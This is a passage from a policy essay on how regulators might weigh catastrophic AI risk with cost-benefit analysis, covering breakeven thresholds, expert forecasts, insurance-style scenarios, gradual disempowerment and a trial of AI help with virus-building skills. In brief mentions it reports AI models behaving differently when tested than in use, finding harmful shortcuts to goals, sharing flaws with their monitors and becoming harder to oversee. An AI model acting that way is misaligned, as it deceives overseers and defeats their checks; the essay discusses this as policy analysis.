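He thinks the barriers are mainly institutional, and that better methods matter less. This is more convincing for asteroids than for AI. Astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often one of a given size hits the Earth, so a review could compare the cost of a telescope with the expected harm. Officials reviewing AI would have no comparable record, and would have to choose a method that works without one before they could recommend anything.

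## Catastrophic AI risk under each method

Suppose Congress orders an agency to regulate developers of frontier AI models. The agency's draft rule requires them to test each model for dangerous abilities, maintain safeguards against misuse, and pay outside experts to check both, at a cost of $1 billion a year. The rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill one million people, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. Nothing like this has happened, so the agency has no past cases from which to calculate the benefit.

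### The breakeven threshold

At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per life, one million deaths come to $14.2 trillion, so the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by about 0.007 percentage points. That threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Annual cost | Deaths in the catastrophe | Breakeven cut in yearly probability | Equivalent to preventing one every |
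|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 million | 0.007 points | 14,200 years |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 0.7 points | 142 years |
| $100 billion | 1 million | 0.7 points | 142 years |
| $100 billion | 10,000 | 70 points | 17 months |

The higher cost could arise even if companies spent no more on compliance. If new models bring $1.2 trillion a year in benefits, a rule that delays those benefits by a month costs $100 billion. The agency's economists should therefore put more effort into estimating delay than into counting the hours companies spend on paperwork.

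The threshold also depends on whose deaths the agency counts. If the million deaths were spread evenly across the world, about 40,000 would be American. An agency that counted only American deaths would need a cut of about 0.17 points.

Whether a rule could plausibly cut the risk by 0.007 percentage points depends on how high the risk is without it. If the yearly probability is 0.1 percent, the rule has to prevent 7 percent of such catastrophes. At 0.01 percent, it has to prevent 70 percent of them, and at 0.005 percent even a perfect rule could not achieve the cut. In October 2025 RAND, an American research organization, published a study of the conditions under which measures against AI risks justify their costs. That is the right question, but someone still has to find out whether those conditions hold.

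### Evidence that a rule reduces the risk

As with other rare events, the agency can't learn much by waiting. If the rule cut the yearly probability from 0.02 to 0.013 percent, the chance of a century without a catastrophe would rise only from 98.0 to 98.7 percent.

Evidence would have to come from the separate steps that lead to a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a capable group tries to start a pandemic with a model's help, and that such an attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding. Multiplying these gives the 0.02 percent annual risk. The rule then breaks even if it stops about 35 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed.

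Tests can provide some evidence about that figure. Specialists can try to get past a model's safeguards, and auditors can check whether the tested safeguards are the ones in use. Researchers can also compare the attack plans of teams with and without access to a model. An early RAND exercise of this kind found that the model made little difference to the plans. That result is weak evidence about today's far more capable models, but an agency could repeat the exercise with each new one.

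Laboratory tests do not show how many groups will attempt an attack, or what they will do when one model refuses. If half of the blocked attackers succeed with a model that the rule does not cover, the safeguards have to stop 70 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, instead of 35 percent.

Agencies would also find it hard to set a baseline for what would happen without the rule. A reader of an essay on AI forecasts pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what an intervention would change, which an overall probability of disaster does not show. For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI developers already work on making their systems controllable, because customers want products that follow instructions. An agency would have to estimate how much of that work would happen anyway and exclude it from both the costs and the benefits of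 the rule.

Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American specialists over three rounds in early 2025. The specialists assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures and expressed limited optimism about them. An agency could not derive the missing percentage from their views, but if it assumed its rule would prevent most catastrophes, it would have to explain why it was more hopeful than the specialists.

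### What forecasters estimate

For the risk without a rule, an agency could start from forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030:

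| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2050, these forecasts imply a yearly probability of about 0.04 percent with slow progress and 0.2 percent with rapid progress. To cut that probability by 0.007 percentage points, the imaginary rule would have to prevent about 17 percent of catastrophes in the slow scenario and 3 percent in the rapid one. The comparison is cautious because an event that killed a tenth of humanity would kill far more than a million people, and smaller catastrophes are presumably more likely.

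The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. A regulator can do little with these figures, because the two thresholds in the definition differ so much in monetary value. Fifty deaths are valued at $710 million, so a rule costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent more than one such event every year to justify its cost. If each event caused $100 billion in damage, preventing one a century would be enough.

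Medians also hide how much forecasters disagree. In a tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites another study in which a group of sceptics put the chance at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent, a 250-fold difference. Part of the confusion is over the word "doom", which some people use to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

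A 250-fold disagreement about the risk may not matter if the rule is cheap. At $14.2 million per life, the death of every American would be a loss of about $4,800 trillion. A rule costing $1 billion a year would therefore break even, counting only extinction, if it lowered the yearly probability by 0.00002 percentage points. The sceptics' estimate of 0.1 percent is roughly 0.0013 percent a year, so they should support such a rule if it removes 2 percent of the risk. If the rule cost $100 billion a year, it would have to lower the probability by 0.002 percentage points, which is more than the sceptics' entire estimate of the yearly risk. The concerned group should still support it if it removed about half a percent of the risk they estimate.

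Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks asking for a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three that nobody has seen. The evidence supports a star on one face in six, which he calls the degree of belief. At most four faces could have a star, so the plausibility is four in six. Someone who had to name a single probability might say one in three, based on the visible faces.

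An expert who gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance may have strong evidence for that figure or almost none. She might be 25 percent certain that it will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't. Or she might be 0.1 percent certain that it will, 0.3 percent certain that it won't, and ignorant about the rest. Both are consistent with a probability of 25 percent, because the ratio of evidence for and against is the same. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong it is that it won't. An agency could use the answers to decide whether to pay for more research before adopting an expensive rule. It could not get a cost-benefit result from them, because experts would assign most of the weight to ignorance.

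### Scenarios for underwriters

Forecasts of a broad category such as "AI catastrophe" give little detail about how it would happen, so nobody can use them to check which disasters a particular safeguard would stop. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose starting with detailed stories of possible disasters and asking insurance underwriters to price them. The researchers worry that analysts treat the worst event on record as the worst that can happen, and that nobody has yet imagined many of the possible AI disasters.

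Their model is an exercise under the US terrorism insurance programme. The government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specified the explosive, the wind and the contaminated area. No such attack had happened anywhere, but insurers could work out how many of their policyholders were in that area.

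For AI, the procedure would run as follows:

1. An agency, insurer or nonprofit writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters estimate the story's probability over a given period and the losses if it happened.
3. Meanwhile, they revise their estimates for known types of disaster in the light of real events.
4. The organization combines the results into an updated estimate of the risk.
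5. It publishes the story and the estimate.
6. It writes a new story and repeats the process.

The people who write the scenarios should work independently of those who assign them probabilities and monetary values, so that a vivid writer does not also judge how likely the scenario is. Carpenter and colleagues also recommend working on several types of risk at once.

Suppose the underwriters have priced three scenarios, with these expected yearly losses:

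- a failure of the power grid: 0.5% × $50 billion = $250 million
- a chemical attack that kills 1,000 people: 0.1% × $14.2 billion = $14 million
- a pandemic that kills a million: 0.01% × $14.2 trillion = $1,420 million

The expected loss totals about $1.7 billion a year. If the imaginary rule halved every risk, it would be worth $842 million, less than its cost. If someone then thought of a second route to a pandemic, as deadly as the first and half as likely, the expected loss would rise by $710 million and the rule would be worth about $1.2 billion, more than its cost. The decision would change even though the actual risk had not.

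This example shows why searching for scenarios is worthwhile, but also how an agency could manipulate the search by adding scenarios until its rule passed. Requiring a full causal chain for each scenario offers some protection because it lets underwriters ask how likely each step is. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to restrain both pessimism and complacency. The agency would also have to check that its scenarios do not overlap, to avoid counting the same disaster twice.

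The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal. Insurers were mainly asked to estimate losses, which they can do from addresses and payrolls, rather than the probability of the attack. Underwriters have no special knowledge of how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is, and they have no past claims to learn from. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot eliminate deep uncertainty. Publishing every story might also give attackers ideas, so an agency would probably have to keep some stories secret.

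### Two calculations of how much to spend

Some economists and philosophers have applied cost-benefit analysis using the probability estimates they have. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending to prevent catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They deliberately give future generations no weight, because a government that gave them full weight would accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would reject this.

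They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and draw on estimates by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. For the next century, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. Combined, these give about 17 percent for the century, or 1.85 percent per decade. Shulman and Thornley think that $400 billion of preventive measures would lower the risk over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine, so the benefit is:

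- 0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points off each American's risk of death
- 0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 expected deaths avoided
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion after discounting

They chose unfavourable figures on purpose. The $7 million was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, when its main value was $11.8 million, and 7 percent was the highest standard discount rate. With the $11.8 million value, a 3 percent discount rate and their own best guess of a 0.5-point reduction, the benefits would be more than 20 times the costs.

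The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest figure. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call that a low bar, and it may be, but it is a judgement that no measurement supports. The package breaks even at about 0.06 percentage points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true figure were half their estimate.

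A package can also pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail. The listed measures total about $320 billion, with only $10 billion for AI safety research and governance and nearly all the rest for defence against pandemics. The AI part would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.0016 percentage points over the decade, a more plausible reduction than 0.1 points. However, the calculation does not test any rule that restricts AI developers.

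Shulman and Thornley's best argument does not depend on unprecedented events. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so measures that cut the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this would mean preventing about a fifth of them. The measures would therefore be worth their cost even if no worse pandemic were possible.

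An AI regulator could look for smaller harms to count in the same way. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. If the safeguards against misuse reduced those losses by 5 percent, the savings alone would cover the imaginary rule's $1 billion cost. Much of the total is fraud that needs no frontier model, so 5 percent may be too much to expect. Officials could check the claim against yearly data.

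Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to find the best level of spending on AI risk alone. His main case assumes that:

- without any spending, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time
- unlimited spending could remove half of that risk
- spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 points
- a life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

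In the model, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67 percent. Jones then ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. On average, the best level was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones said in the interview that he could not give the exact figure for the best level of spending but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

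These results look too high for the assumptions behind them. In the main case, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. The March 2025 version appears to count all ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year's worth when calculating what people give up. If the full cost is counted, the main case justifies no spending. On Jones's other assumptions, the first dollar pays for itself only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent.

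That does not show that spending on AI safety is wasteful, because Jones makes a very pessimistic assumption about how well it works. In his model, society pays about $31 trillion for a 0.25-point reduction in risk, while Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to buy a 0.1-point reduction. His cost per point is about 30 times theirs, and neither figure comes from data. Jones also assumes that more spending always lowers the risk, but some safety research may help developers build more powerful models sooner.

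Jones starts from a simpler argument, which is sound. Anyone who values her life at $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of death. Across the whole population, that comes to more than a year's GDP, but the money is worth spending only if it reduces the risk enough.

### Whether to use the probabilities at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory, which exists for asteroids but not for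 AI. The third is to rely on judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ by orders of magnitude.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is also little help in judging their estimates of catastrophic AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and a trillion under another. Someone could therefore have an excellent record on elections and still overstate the risk of rare disasters by a factor of thousands.

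They also argue that a government that limits people's freedom has a moral duty to give them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained guess does not qualify. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk of extinction.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that governments have long regulated hazards that nobody could quantify precisely, and that the moral principle would invalidate many existing laws. He recommends maximin, which he thinks favours regulating now over waiting for better figures when a new technology poses a more than trivial risk of catastrophe.

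Tokson also thinks experts can estimate the risk by multiplying its parts: the chance that someone builds AI with superhuman abilities, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then wipes us out. There are partial precedents for each, such as machines that beat people at chess, systems that found harmful shortcuts to their goals, and species that humans drove to extinction. These precedents contradict the claim that history offers no guidance, but they do not produce a usable number. If each part could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the product could be from 0.1 to 73 percent.

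He relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. Jones, citing a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, reports a median of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. That sensitivity to wording supports Narayanan and Kapoor, although even 5 percent would be alarming if it were roughly right.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an agency should not put a survey median into a formula and treat the result as a finding. Their advice on restrictions is harder to defend, because the claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk is also an estimate about an unprecedented event. One reader asked them whether uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. They had already answered that whoever wants to limit freedom must carry the burden of proof. That principle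 establishes who has to produce evidence, but an agency still needs to know how much is enough. The breakeven threshold gives a partial answer, since a cheap rule needs much less support than an expensive one.

### When the rule carries catastrophic risks too

A strict AI rule could contribute to a catastrophe. It might delay a model that would have helped scientists stop a natural pandemic, or push development towards countries and companies that take less care. Suppose the imaginary rule lowers the yearly chance of a million-death AI catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, but raises the chance of an equally deadly natural pandemic by 0.015 points because vaccines arrive later. The net reduction of 0.005 points is worth $710 million a year, so the rule's benefits no longer cover its cost.

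A regulator following maximin would not have seen this. A million people die in the worst case with or without the rule, so the regulator would reject it because of its cost, even if it removed nearly all of the AI risk and barely increased the other risk. Tokson accepts that regulation would be unjustified if its uncertain harms outweighed its benefits, but officials have to compare likelihoods, at least roughly, to judge that.

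Taken literally, a burden-shifting rule would ban every new model, including those that might save lives. A developer would need about 43,000 years of use without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that its model's yearly risk was below 0.007 percent.

Policies that help even if the risk is negligible are also hard to find when regulating and not regulating both carry dangers. Requiring developers to report serious incidents is probably one, since it costs little and causes little delay. A licence that holds up every new model is not, because the delay would bring little benefit if the danger were small. The licence might be the better policy if the danger were large, but Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would reject it either way.

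Jones found in earlier work that relatively large risks from AI can be worth taking if AI also lowers mortality. This matters for any rule that slows development, because the people who would die from slower medical progress count as much as those who might die in a catastrophe. An agency should therefore estimate the effect of the delay separately from the effect of the safeguards. A safeguard that works after release, such as monitoring for misuse, might keep much of the benefit and avoid most of the delay.

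### Numbers with a separate argument in words

In 2022, Phillips-Robins, who denies that deep uncertainty exists in practical policymaking, proposed amending Circular A-4 to tell agencies to quantify catastrophic risks as far as possible and to make a full written case for the policy alongside the numbers. He also proposed a separate executive order that would require each relevant agency to report every year on the catastrophic risks in its field, with experts' estimates and proposals for action.

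He rejects precaution as a substitute for numbers, partly because it does not help officials choose between measures. No available policy rules out a pandemic, so a health department cannot use maximin to choose between buying masks and funding vaccines. Like Sunstein, he notes that limiting precaution to realistic threats requires estimating their probability, and he thinks an agency that has an estimate might as well do the cost-benefit analysis.

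He wants the argument in words because numbers can mislead when the stakes are extreme. When a risk has fat tails, the expected loss may depend mostly on how extreme an outcome analysts choose to include. Numbers can also lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes override everything else. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion or more. At $600 trillion, a $1 billion rule is worth adopting if it lowers the chance of extinction by just 1 in 600,000, and it is easy to invent a scenario in which a rule would do that.

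Ignoring small probabilities also creates a problem. Nearly everyone would accept a very slightly lower chance of success in exchange for saving many more lives. But a long enough series of such trades ends with a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of people, and it is hard to say which trade was the mistake. Phillips-Robins's practical answer is to treat extraordinary claims with extra doubt. Most policies have modest effects, so when a rough calculation suggests that one would save billions of lives, the most likely explanation is often an error in the calculation.

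For the imaginary rule, the numerical part would contain the threshold of 0.007 points, a range for the yearly risk and a range for the share of catastrophes prevented. The written part would explain who might cause the catastrophe, which step the safeguards would block, and why attackers would not simply use another model. If nobody could write a convincing explanation, the agency would have good reason to distrust a favourable number.

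The proposal does not specify what agencies should do when quantitative estimates and qualitative arguments support different conclusions. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave both for filtered vents but never said how much the qualitative factors had to be worth to justify the vents. The guidance would be stronger if it required agencies to connect the two, for example by stating which number each argument should change and in which direction. LawAI, the institute that published Phillips-Robins's proposal, later went further and asked the White House to use a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects. The 2003 circular, now back in force, contains neither idea.

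### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Defence in depth is the obvious qualitative factor for AI safeguards. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, and prepare to shut it down. If each of these three layers fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a thousand.

That calculation depends heavily on the layers failing independently. If a single cause defeats all three layers in 1 percent of cases, the combined failure rate rises to about 1.1 percent, 11 times the original figure. The loss of power at Fukushima was such a cause. For AI, the cause could be a flaw that the main model shares with the model that monitors it.

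Nuclear engineers can look for common causes of failure because they know how pumps and valves fail, and because a reactor does not respond to being inspected. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that an AI model may behave differently in a test than in use. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence that the layer being tested works. Containment may also come too late if a system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Reactor operators have detailed emergency plans, but AI developers have not agreed on what should trigger an emergency response.

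Nuclear regulators can also compare their estimates with an agreed standard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces accepted limits on risk to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, and notes that governments have not agreed on any for AI. Without such a limit, an agency could calculate that three layers fail one time in a thousand and still not know whether that was good enough.

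AI capabilities also spread in a way that reactors do not. According to Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), a capability becomes cheaper to reproduce once one developer has shown that it is possible, so more people have reason to acquire it. Safeguards on the leading models therefore protect the public less over time. If the imaginary rule lowered the yearly risk by 0.02 points at first and that reduction halved every year, the reduction would fall below the breakeven threshold within two years. The agency would then have to extend the rule to more developers or show that the early protection gave others time to prepare.

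Preparing for accidents deserves more weight in AI than in reactor safety, where prevention comes first. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that countries and firms prepared for recurring accidents could do better than those that only race ahead.

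Measures that limit the damage are also easier to justify under several methods. If a pandemic that would kill a million people has a 0.02 percent chance of happening each year, stockpiles and fast vaccine production that halved the deaths would be worth about $1.4 billion a year. Maximin can support these measures because they make the worst outcome less bad. They would also work against natural pandemics, so Narayanan and Kapoor's test could favour them too, and officials could estimate part of the benefit from past outbreaks. But stockpiles and vaccines would do little against a loss of control over AI systems.

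## AI risks that leave little evidence

Some of the harms that people fear from AI, unlike a pandemic, might never produce an event that anyone could point to. In a November 2025 post, *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, the AI safety writer Wei Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Decision-makers therefore cannot readily see, understand or verify an illegible risk, even if it is real.

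With an illegible risk, a specialist may have a good estimate, but the officials who need it cannot follow or check her reasoning. Such a risk need not be improbable or deeply uncertain, and risks of those kinds can be legible. A large asteroid strike is very unlikely this century, but astronomers can show a minister the orbit of any asteroid they have found. Nobody can defend a probability for the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, yet officials understand what it would do to coastal cities, and satellites would show it happening. Legibility also depends on the audience, since a flaw in a bank's lending model may be obvious to its analysts but not to its board.

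Dai worries that work on legible problems can backfire. If leaders delay releasing powerful AI only until the problems they can see are solved, each solution brings the release closer and leaves less time for the other problems. Several commenters doubted that leaders wait at all. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". This is a good objection to Dai's advice on what researchers should work on, but it matters less for regulators, because an agency usually has to show evidence of a harm before it can make a rule, regardless of how cautious companies are.

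### Losing influence without an accident

Readers of the post asked for examples. One commenter suggested gradual disempowerment. Dai's follow-up list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the related danger that advanced AI will concentrate resources and power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on human work. A government funded by income tax needs citizens who are healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. If AI does most of the work and taxes on AI companies fund the government, the government has less reason to care what citizens want. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions would also lose business to firms that let AI decide.

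The obvious remedies may shift the problem without solving it. If the state shares out the profits from AI, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a state that relies on them less than before.

A cost-benefit analysis might record much of this process as a gain. Labour has long received about 60 percent of American GDP. Suppose that AI doubles GDP from $31 trillion to $62 trillion while labour's share falls to 35 percent. Total wages rise from $18.6 trillion to $21.7 trillion, so workers earn $3.1 trillion more a year, although most of the economy no longer depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues think crime might fall and public services might improve too. An analyst could put a dollar value on each of these changes but would have no figure for the loss of influence.

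Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. These would be useful but hard to interpret. If AI makes 40 percent of a company's big decisions, its managers may have lost control or may simply have a good tool. The researchers list how to tell these cases apart as an open question, along with when a loss of control becomes critical.

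Breakeven analysis gives an unhelpful number here. A rule that costs $1 billion a year costs each American about $3 a year, and most people would surely pay that to keep their influence over their government, but it is uncertain whether the rule would preserve that influence.

The case for gradual disempowerment is so far an argument about incentives, with little direct observation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes it and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for gaps in the mechanism. One step that needs more support is why voters would not stop the process while they still had the power to. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion. Researchers can check parts of that story now, for example by studying whether governments that live on oil revenue listen less to their citizens, a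 comparison that Kulveit and colleagues draw.

### A risk that researchers can test

The fear that AI will help amateurs make biological weapons is much easier to investigate. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves the main skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with their safety filters off.

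The main test in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was whether people could grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing people's chances considerably or more than doubling them. If AI had truly doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

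The intermediate results slightly favoured AI. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the stage. In the AI group, 69 percent of people grew cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

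The trial is weaker evidence about later models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA task. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that they lacked practical skill. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, often because the AI had given the others bad advice. Of those 29, 41 percent succeeded. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and been as skilled as those 29, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

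According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves rather than only advising people, which the 2025 trial did not test. On the other hand, the trial's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to build or find. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

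Even an inconclusive trial led some forecasters to revise their risk estimates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median guess was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish, about five times the true figure. The participants also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who later saw the trial's result, 26 lowered that estimate, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

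Nobody can run a controlled trial on the loss of human influence, because there is no second economy without AI to serve as a control. Smaller experiments are possible. A benefits office could give AI advice to half of its caseworkers and count how often they overrule it each month. That would show whether people in one office stop exercising judgement, but it would not show that a society has lost control.

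### Why rules may drift towards measurable harms

This difference in evidence is likely to affect which rules governments write. Suppose an agency has enough staff to write only one AI rule this year. One option would prevent $300 million a year in fraud, which officials can document. The other addresses a harm that would cost $10 billion a year, but the head of the agency thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the harm is real. If the second rule would stop all of the harm, its expected benefit by her estimate is $1 billion a year. She may still choose the fraud rule, because she can defend it to OIRA and in court.

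The choice then reinforces itself, because the fraud rule produces data that support the next fraud rule, while the other harm remains as obscure as before. Companies adapt to this focus too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of bias in language models. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but the model still associates groups with different words and ideas in ways that are harder to spot. Similarly, one well-studied pollutant came to account for most of the benefits that officials counted in American environmental rules.

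A rule against a measurable harm could make an unmeasured one worse. If a regulator told banks to let AI systems approve or block every payment, fraud might fall by a documented amount, but bank staff would make fewer decisions, which is the unmeasured harm.

The prediction fits agencies better than legislatures. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws against catastrophes that have never happened, and the EU's incident rules cover harm to fundamental rights. But politicians also ask for evidence. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and members of Congress who opposed the bill complained that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Mass casualties are the most tangible of the catastrophic risks, so a bill against the gradual loss of human influence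 would presumably have fared worse.

Regulators are sometimes right to focus on harms they can measure. An agency can check whether a fraud rule works and repeal it if it doesn't, and some risks that leave little evidence will turn out not to exist. The danger is that officials will assume the harms they can measure are the only ones.

### Computing thresholds and test scores

Regulators who cannot measure a danger often measure something they hope is correlated with it. For frontier AI, this is usually the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, as in the state and European laws. A developer can estimate this amount before training starts, and models trained with more computation have generally been more capable.

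The link between training computation and danger weakens as methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years and 10^24 in four. A fixed threshold would then miss models as dangerous as the ones it was meant to catch. A small model trained on biological data might also be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements, and a user can make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools.

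Casper and colleagues accept that computation is a poor proxy for risk but defend it for rules that only require paperwork. They argue that it may be the only workable measure until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. The cost of covering a harmless model does depend heavily on what the rule requires. If a threshold wrongly covers five models and each developer spends $50,000 on forms, the mistake costs $250,000. If the rule instead delays each model by a month, and each would have earned $10 million a day, it delays $1.5 billion in revenue. Their argument is weaker for the opposite error, because a dangerous model below the threshold escapes the rule whether it requires paperwork or a delay.

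Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge can overstate or understate the danger, even though they seem to be a more direct measure of it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, written by a co-author of the novice trial. Yet the trial, which included o3, found no significant gain in the laboratory. A test could also understate the danger if users later learn to get more out of the same model. Once models beat the experts, a high score no longer helps a regulator tell them apart.

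Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal things that a score does not show. But the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening.

Gradual disempowerment depends on how widely people hand over decisions to AI, which neither a computing threshold nor a virology test measures. A modest model that screens job applicants, approves loans and drafts laws in thousands of offices could reduce human influence more than a huge one that stays in a laboratory. A regulator concerned about this would need figures on how organizations use AI.

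### How much proof to demand
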